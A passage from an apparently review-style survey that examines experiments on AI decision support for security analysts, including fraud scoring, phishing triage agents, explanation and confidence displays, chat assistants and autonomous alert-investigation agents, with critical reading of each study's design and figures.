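The last column gives the cost of wrong decisions as a share of what the retailer would have earned from perfect ones. In this calculation, missing a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, while blocking a legitimate one costs $80. The measure is more informative than accuracy here, because an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85% of the time, more often than analysts were in any of the seven conditions.

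Analysts were faster and more accurate with the score than with the data alone, but the score hardly changed the revenue lost, because most of the gain in accuracy came from blocking fewer legitimate purchases. Fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase, because the researchers counted ten minutes for each escalation and the share of purchases escalated fell from 5.9% to 2.2%.

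Explanations then slowed the analysts down again without improving their decisions. The genuine explanations did no better than the placebos. Analysts caught less fraud in all five explanation conditions than with the score alone, but each condition had only about 75 fraudulent purchases, and the differences for the genuine explanations weren't statistically significant. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results, although practice would normally make people faster.

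The analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, although LIME also had the highest revenue loss. With the placebo explanations, they were about as confident as with the score alone. They evidently recognised that the placebos were poor, but did not make worse decisions with them. In interviews afterwards, they said the genuine explanations had helped them focus on parts of the data, and they asked to see how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

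Three analysts at one company can't represent the profession. The experiment also can't measure overreliance directly, because the analysts saw scores from the uncertain middle of the model's range instead of verdicts they could accept or reject.

### Wrong verdicts with a plausible rationale

Microsoft's experiment on phishing triage used clear verdicts and many more professionals. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports results from 167 external security analysts, who each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 had no help. A second group of 56 saw the verdicts of Microsoft's AI agent and could open its written rationales, and the emails it classified as malicious came first in their queue. The remaining 59 had the same queue order but didn't know about the agent.

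The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails collected for the experiment, so Bono created some. For a malicious email impersonating Microsoft 365, for example, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached the agent's rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Unlike the reversed verdicts in the spam experiment, these errors came with explanations that supported them. Each analyst's queue contained one missed attack and one false alarm of this kind.

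| Agent's verdict | Truth | Emails per queue | Control group correct | Group with agent correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | Malicious | 4 | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious | Not malicious | 1 | 52% | 46% |
| Not malicious | Not malicious | 19 | 65% | 86% |
| Not malicious | Malicious | 1 | 83% | 54% |

Weighting these figures by the number of emails gives an overall accuracy of about 68% for the control group and 83% for analysts with the agent. But when the agent missed an attack, 26 of the 56 analysts who had it accepted its verdict, whereas only 9 of the 52 controls got that email wrong. The invented table shows much the same pattern. The two groups caught about the same share of all malicious emails (81% with the agent and 82% without), so the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms.

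Accepting the agent's benign verdicts was reasonable given how Bono scored the task. The analysts knew that 95% of those verdicts were correct. They earned one point for correctly identifying a harmless email and four for a malicious one, and were paid partly for speed. An analyst who accepted a benign verdict without reading the email could expect 0.95 points, while one who called the email malicious could expect 0.20. The result shows how people respond to a usually reliable agent under time pressure, and many SOCs work under those conditions.

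Bono's experiment doesn't show how much the rationale contributed. No group saw the verdict without the rationale, and some analysts may never have opened it because it was in a text file in the email's folder. The group that had only the new queue order could help separate the effect of the order from the effect of the agent's advice, but Bono compares responses to the agent's errors only with those of the control group.

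Bono emphasises that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes a perfect agent that automatically closes the emails it judges benign, and 83% of the gain comes from analysts no longer reading those emails. Bono recommends closing them automatically because analysts tend to agree with the benign verdicts. However, 30 of the 56 analysts caught the attack the agent missed, and nobody would catch it if the agent closed the email. Bono reports that the agent identifies close to 80% of malicious emails in Microsoft's internal measurements on larger samples, so about one in five malicious emails would be closed unread.

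### Explanation styles compared with each other

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation in an experiment with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, in an order that varied between participants. Rajhans is a senior manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

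The confidence display used bars and colour. The written rationale was two or three sentences long. The counterfactual explanation sometimes came with sliders for trying other values. The hybrid showed a confidence bar and let participants open a rationale underneath it.

| Measure | Confidence | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
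| Average time (seconds) | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

Rajhans reports that all four measures differed significantly between styles. The hybrid and counterfactual styles were both significantly more accurate than the other two, but did not differ significantly from each other. Counterfactuals imposed the highest workload.

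Rajhans reports a surprisingly high F statistic for accuracy, 18.42. This statistic compares the differences between styles with the variation in individual results. With only four alerts per style, a participant could score only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so individual results should vary a lot. Averages like these would normally give an F of around 3, close to the border of statistical significance. For F to reach 18.42, participants' results would have to be far more consistent than chance usually allows.

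Nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so even the hybrid's 82% might be no better than people would have achieved with the AI's recommendation alone. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was wrong or separate those alerts from the rest. He says novices tended to accept written rationales too readily, but gives no separate figures for analysts and students. The "trust calibration" score can't show whether people trusted the system too much, because it comes from a questionnaire that only measures how much they trusted it.

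Poinkar and Kazi (2026) claim a larger effect for their system, ExTriage, in *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres*. They report that 24 professional analysts took an average of 47.3 seconds per alert with a label alone, 15.4 with SHAP added, and 8.2 with SHAP and a counterfactual. If this were right, an explanation could cut triage time by more than 80%, even though it gives analysts more to read.

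The design as described can't support that conclusion. Every analyst worked under all three conditions, with 30 alerts in each, but Poinkar and Kazi don't say whether they varied the order or reused the alerts. If everyone started with the label alone, practice could explain much of the improvement, and if the alerts were reused, analysts could have remembered them. A third of the alerts were "borderline", and it isn't clear what counted as a correct answer for those. The paper also describes the 47 seconds in one place as the time with a label and in another as the time for analysts working alone.

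Poinkar and Kazi don't report how often the label was wrong or what analysts did when it was, so the speed could come from analysts accepting the system's label without checking it. They also estimate that 600 fewer false positives a day would save about 30 analyst-hours, but at 47 seconds each, it would save only about eight. The reported times shouldn't count as evidence that explanations speed up triage until a more fully described experiment reproduces them.

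### Confidence displays

Confidence displays take less time to read than lists of features, and they should help an analyst decide which verdicts to check. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, tested the effects of misleading displays. The 184 participants, from the general public, answered 20 logic puzzles, then saw an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles.

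On eight puzzles, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw its advice. On seven others, the confidence label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only two points. Participants often followed wrong answers labeled high-confidence and rejected correct answers labeled low-confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of label calibrated and the second miscalibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated malware detector will misclassify about one in ten of the files it scores at 90%, and an analyst needs evidence about the file to recognise those errors. The experiment also had no condition that gave participants the AI's answer alone, so it didn't test whether a confidence label is better than none.

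*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes an interface that combines calibrated confidence, a warning when the model is uncertain, and a recommendation based on how harmful each type of error is. If a missed attack counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system recommends escalating any alert with at least a 1 in 11 chance of being an attack. With one of the paper's two models, missed attacks fell from 23,693 to 2,286, while false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396.

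Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated people who followed a fixed rule for each interface, with no real analysts taking part. The improvement therefore comes from assuming that users of the new interface would escalate at a much lower score. A SOC could get the same result by changing the threshold in its software. The paper describes a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners, partly in the past tense, but leaves it to future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

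In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed people triaging simulated alerts, although not all of them were SOC analysts. They report that participants accepted recommendations more often when the wording was assertive, and that some mentioned the system's tone as a reason. This would matter for written explanations, because a language model can sound certain about a wrong verdict. But the paper doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect.

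Malamas and Koutras also say that people who met a misleading recommendation early kept overriding the system later, even after it had improved. This is plausible, but it is hard to see how the experiment they describe could have shown it. Everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same system behaviour, so there was no comparison group without the early error.

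## Controlled experiments with interactive assistants

A fixed explanation answers a question its designer chose in advance. An analyst investigating the finance laptop's alert may have a different question, such as whether any other machine has contacted the same address, and an assistant with access to the logs could look that up. Experiments with such assistants are harder to interpret, however, because participants who ask different questions get different explanations. A question can also influence the answer, for example if it includes the analyst's own guess. The results therefore depend on both the assistant and the participants' skill at questioning it.

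Other assistants show the records that seem most relevant to an alert without waiting for a question. Practitioners asked for this kind of context in interviews, but the software's selection also leaves some records out.

### Three kinds of explanation from an assistant

An assistant's answer about the laptop could include any of these explanations:

| Subject | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The event | The address belongs to the company's backup supplier | Open the supplier's record |
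| A separate detector's output | The detector gave 0.75 mainly because the destination was rare | Change that feature and run the detector again |
| The assistant's own verdict | It classified the upload as benign because the supplier is approved | Hide the supplier's record and ask again |

An analyst can check the claim about the event quickly if the answer links to the record. Checking the claim about the detector requires access to the model, so designers usually have to do it before deployment. The assistant's reasons for its own verdict are the hardest to check. A language model generates those reasons as more text, and they can be plausible even if they didn't determine the verdict. A log of the assistant's searches at least shows what evidence it had at the time.

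One fluent sentence can combine all three explanations, but an analyst who confirms that the address belongs to the supplier has verified only the claim about the event.

### Emails and network traffic

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on two tasks, with 34 people judging emails and 24 judging network traffic. None was a professional security analyst. In the email task, each person judged three emails alone and three with Llama2-7B, a small open model, in an order that varied between participants. In the traffic task, each person judged two samples alone and then two with GPT-4, which could also run code to analyse the data.

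The results use three measures. Precision $P$ is the share of items called attacks that really were attacks, and recall $R$ is the share of attacks that people identified. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Task | Who decided | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emails | Participants alone | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Emails | Participants with assistant | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
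| Emails | Assistant alone | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Traffic | Participants alone | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Traffic | Participants with assistant | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Traffic | Assistant alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

In both tasks, people with an assistant had a higher F1 than either people or the assistant alone. The largest gain was in recall on network traffic. Tariq and colleagues suggest this was partly because they had told GPT-4 to treat every event as potentially malicious. But GPT-4 alone missed half the intrusions, so its analysis may have helped people more than that instruction did.

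The gain is also based on few decisions. The published ratios are consistent with participants identifying 24 of 41 intrusions without help and 18 of 24 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, since every participant judged traffic without help first.

Participants changed a wrong answer to a right one 28 times after correct advice. They changed a right answer to a wrong one eight times after incorrect advice, three in the email task and five in the traffic task. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones partly because only 9% of the assistants' responses about emails and 13% of those about traffic were incorrect, although many others were inconclusive.

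In the email task, people were more likely to follow advice that sounded definite. The regression coefficient was 1.57, which means the odds of following definite advice were $e^{1.57}$, or about 4.8, times the odds of following tentative advice. If half of the participants would follow a tentative answer, about 83% would follow a definite one. Tariq and colleagues report that people accepted confidently worded answers even when they were wrong, and sometimes ignored correct answers that were worded tentatively. They don't say how many of the eight harmful changes followed confident wording. They also didn't randomize the wording, so the assistant may have used the most definite wording for emails that participants found easy anyway.

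Some participants used the assistant's description of the event to question its verdict. One thought a traffic sample was an intrusion, but GPT-4 classified it as normal while pointing out somewhat suspicious values. The participant noticed the conflict and kept their own answer. Another participant wanted to ask whether an email's sender belonged to their organisation, which the assistant could not determine.

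Both models were old by the time the paper appeared, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes, so the experiment is a poor guide to how accurate people would be with a current assistant. The effect of confident wording may persist with newer models, since it depends on how people respond to advice.

### ContextBuddy and choosing what to show

In the traffic task, people had to decide for themselves what to ask. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that choice in *ContextBuddy*. Their software learns which groups of measurements, such as packet counts or timing, analysts consulted in past investigations, and suggests the most useful groups for a new alert. The context it suggests is narrower than what practitioners usually ask for, because it doesn't include the machine's owner or role.

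The researchers had no records of real analysts' investigations, so they trained ContextBuddy on simulated ones. The simulated analysts were programs rewarded for classifying alerts correctly without repeatedly requesting the same information. When ContextBuddy advised these programs on new alerts, their F1 rose by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on another. The programs accepted a suggestion if it raised a classifier's confidence, so this result doesn't show how people would use the suggestions.

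The human experiment had 13 participants, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each classified four alerts in each of three conditions. One of the first two conditions showed all the measurements and the other showed only those ContextBuddy had selected, with the order varying between participants. In the third, participants could add measurements to ContextBuddy's selection or remove measurements from it. All three conditions included SHAP explanations.

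| Measurements shown | Accuracy | Average time per alert (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 65.4% | 187 |
| ContextBuddy's selection | 86.5% | 142 |
| Selection that participants could change | 65.4% | 183 |

The paper reports a 21.1% gain in accuracy, but this is in percentage points. Correct answers rose from 34 to 45 out of 52, a relative increase of 32%. The 24% reduction in time is relative.

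Seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from one type of alert, a harmless event that the classifier tended to mistake for an attack. No participant judged this type correctly when shown all the measurements, while seven of the 13 did when shown ContextBuddy's selection. Each participant judged only one such alert per condition, so the gain depends heavily on a few examples.

The benefit disappeared when people could change the selection, and again nobody classified the harmless event correctly. This condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. Still, the result does not support the idea that more control helps beginners, who may not know which measurements to ignore. A professional might use the same control better.

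Participants were much more accurate with ContextBuddy's selection than with all the measurements, but their trust was slightly lower (4.95 against 5.23). A developer who relied on trust ratings might have chosen the worse display.

### Language-model text about a detector

Language models can also turn SHAP values into prose. Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Explain AI?*, first tested whether GPT-5 and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, could explain a detector without SHAP values. They trained a random forest on each of three network datasets. They gave the language models a description of each detector and 50 sample rows with its predictions, then asked which features had most influenced the detector.

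On the first dataset, which had six features, GPT-5 named on average two of the three features that SHAP and LIME ranked most important, and GPT-OSS-20B named one. Picking three features at random would match 1.5 on average, so GPT-5 did a little better than chance and GPT-OSS-20B did worse. On the dataset with 41 features, GPT-5 matched one and GPT-OSS-20B matched none.

Both models overrated the "user agent", which records the program a visitor claims to be using, although the detector barely relied on it. The researchers attribute such errors to semantic bias, in which a language model judges a feature by its usual meaning. An analyst could easily believe such an explanation because the feature it names would be plausible evidence of an attack.

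The researchers then added the SHAP and LIME results to the prompt. They report that this made the explanations much more faithful, but give no agreement scores for the new explanations. Even perfect agreement would mainly show that the language model had copied the right features from its prompt, and any errors in SHAP or LIME would remain.

In the user study, 38 people compared SHAP and LIME plots alone with text that GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B each wrote based on SHAP and LIME. Only six participants had advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. GPT-5's text was preferred by 22 participants, GPT-OSS-20B's by 13, and the plots by three. Participants seem to have chosen the text mainly because it was easier to read, since 21 found the plots technically adequate and 19 said the same of GPT-5's text.

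This preference is not evidence of accuracy. Participants didn't have to judge any alerts, and Freitas and colleagues didn't test text about a wrong prediction, which participants might have found just as clear.

### Descriptions of malware code

A description of malware code is about the program, so an analyst can check it against the code. In *Feasibility Study for Supporting Static Malware Analysis Using LLM*, Fujii and Yamagishi (2024) had GPT-4 describe 62 functions from one sample of Babuk, a ransomware program. When they supplied decompiled code, which resembles the original source code, the best descriptions covered 10 of the 11 capabilities in a published analysis. When they supplied disassembled code, which is closer to raw machine instructions, the best descriptions covered three.

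Six malware analysts used GPT-4's descriptions to answer four questions about the program, then rated the descriptions an average of 3.17 out of 4 for practicality. One question asked which function carried out commands from the attacker's server, and the correct answer was that no function did. This was a useful test of whether the descriptions would mislead analysts, because the prompt had told GPT-4 to focus on suspicious parts. One analyst complained that the descriptions linked unrelated details to malicious behaviour. But the paper reports the ratings and not how many answers were right, so it is unclear whether any analyst wrongly named a function.

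The two analysts with the most malware experience did their own analysis first, then read the descriptions to check for differences. The others read them before or during the analysis. Reading them first could save more time, but it also lets a wrong description influence where the analyst looks. Fujii and Yamagishi couldn't measure either effect, because all six analysts had the descriptions and worked on the same sample.

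In a larger study of reverse engineering, *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novices and 24 experts for more than 109 hours as they worked on two puzzle programs designed to resemble real software. With language models, novices understood the software about twice as fast and reached the experts' level, mainly thanks to function summaries, while experts gained almost nothing. Experienced analysts might therefore benefit less from ContextBuddy and the chatbots than beginners did.

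### What professional analysts ask

Professionals also seem to use assistants differently. Participants in the email experiment asked for a classification in 49% of their questions, compared with about 4% for eSentire's analysts using GPT-4 at work. The tasks were different, though, because the participants only had to classify emails.

Ndichu and colleagues note that 41% of the professionals' conversations with GPT-4 were one-off, which suggests that analysts often used it as a reference tool instead of working through a case with it. An experiment that requires a long conversation about every alert would not represent this kind of use.

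Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners who had used language models and identified 15 uses. The practitioners blamed the tools' limitations less on the models than on their SOCs' lack of readiness and on human tendencies that lead to overreliance. If they are right, a better model alone might not fix these limitations.

Banstola and colleagues describe a study by Kramer and colleagues in which 18 professional analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Omissions are harder to notice than errors because the summary contains no statement for the analyst to check. When analysts and the model wrote the summaries together, they could be more readable and take less effort.

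There is less randomised evidence on conversation itself. Bono's phishing trial gave analysts a verdict and a written rationale, but not a chatbot to question. Bono compared analysts who saw these with analysts who had only the new queue order, and attributes 13–22% of the productivity gain to knowing about the agent and seeing its verdicts and explanations. A similar trial could measure the value of asking questions by giving one group a fixed rationale and another the same rationale with a chat window.

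### What a reviewer must see in an automated investigation

Assistants that investigate alerts on their own create a different problem, because the analyst sees only the evidence the assistant collected. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five investigation methods on the same 1,247 alerts. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and could search a working SIEM. The best method dismissed 40.4% of the 225 attack-related alerts. Most of these alerts came from scans of a web server, which some SOCs would treat as failed attempts and not escalate, so the figure is not the share of successful break-ins that the method missed.

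The search records show that the ReAct method, which chooses each search after seeing the result of the last, wrongly dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found anything, but only 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may just mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or machine. If an agent reports "no further suspicious activity" on the finance laptop, the reviewer needs to see what it searched for, which period it covered and whether the search returned nothing or failed to run.

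Asking the model to review its own work often made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, and 74 of these 95 changes came without any new records. In another, it corrected 25 and reversed 132. A reviewer should therefore be able to see the original verdict, the final one, and any evidence the agent found in between, because a final report that shows only the revised reasoning would hide the change.

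Four of the five methods also found less evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. In a SOC, dismissals need more evidence than escalations, because an analyst may never look at a dismissed alert again. The reviewer needs to know which records support the benign explanation, not just that the agent found no sign of an attack.

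An assistant can reach the wrong verdict even when it has the right evidence. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model received up to 25 events behind each alert and details such as a user's role and usual hours. It closed about 90% of the false positives, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts where those events included part of an attack. This left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no alert in the queue. Analysts who review only the remaining alerts can't correct these mistakes, so a SOC would also have to check a sample of the closed ones.

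Tsegai and colleagues used their findings to design AIDA, in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. The third agent requires stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. On the same alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack-related ones and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It records every search, including empty and failed ones, and each proposed verdict and challenge.

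In a second test, AIDA missed one attack because it searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs. The search returned only the original alert, and all three agents agreed on the wrong verdict. An analyst reading the ledger could notice that AIDA had found no independent evidence, whereas the agents' agreement might look reassuring in a short summary. The researchers haven't yet tested whether analysts who have the ledger catch such mistakes, or how long they take to read it.
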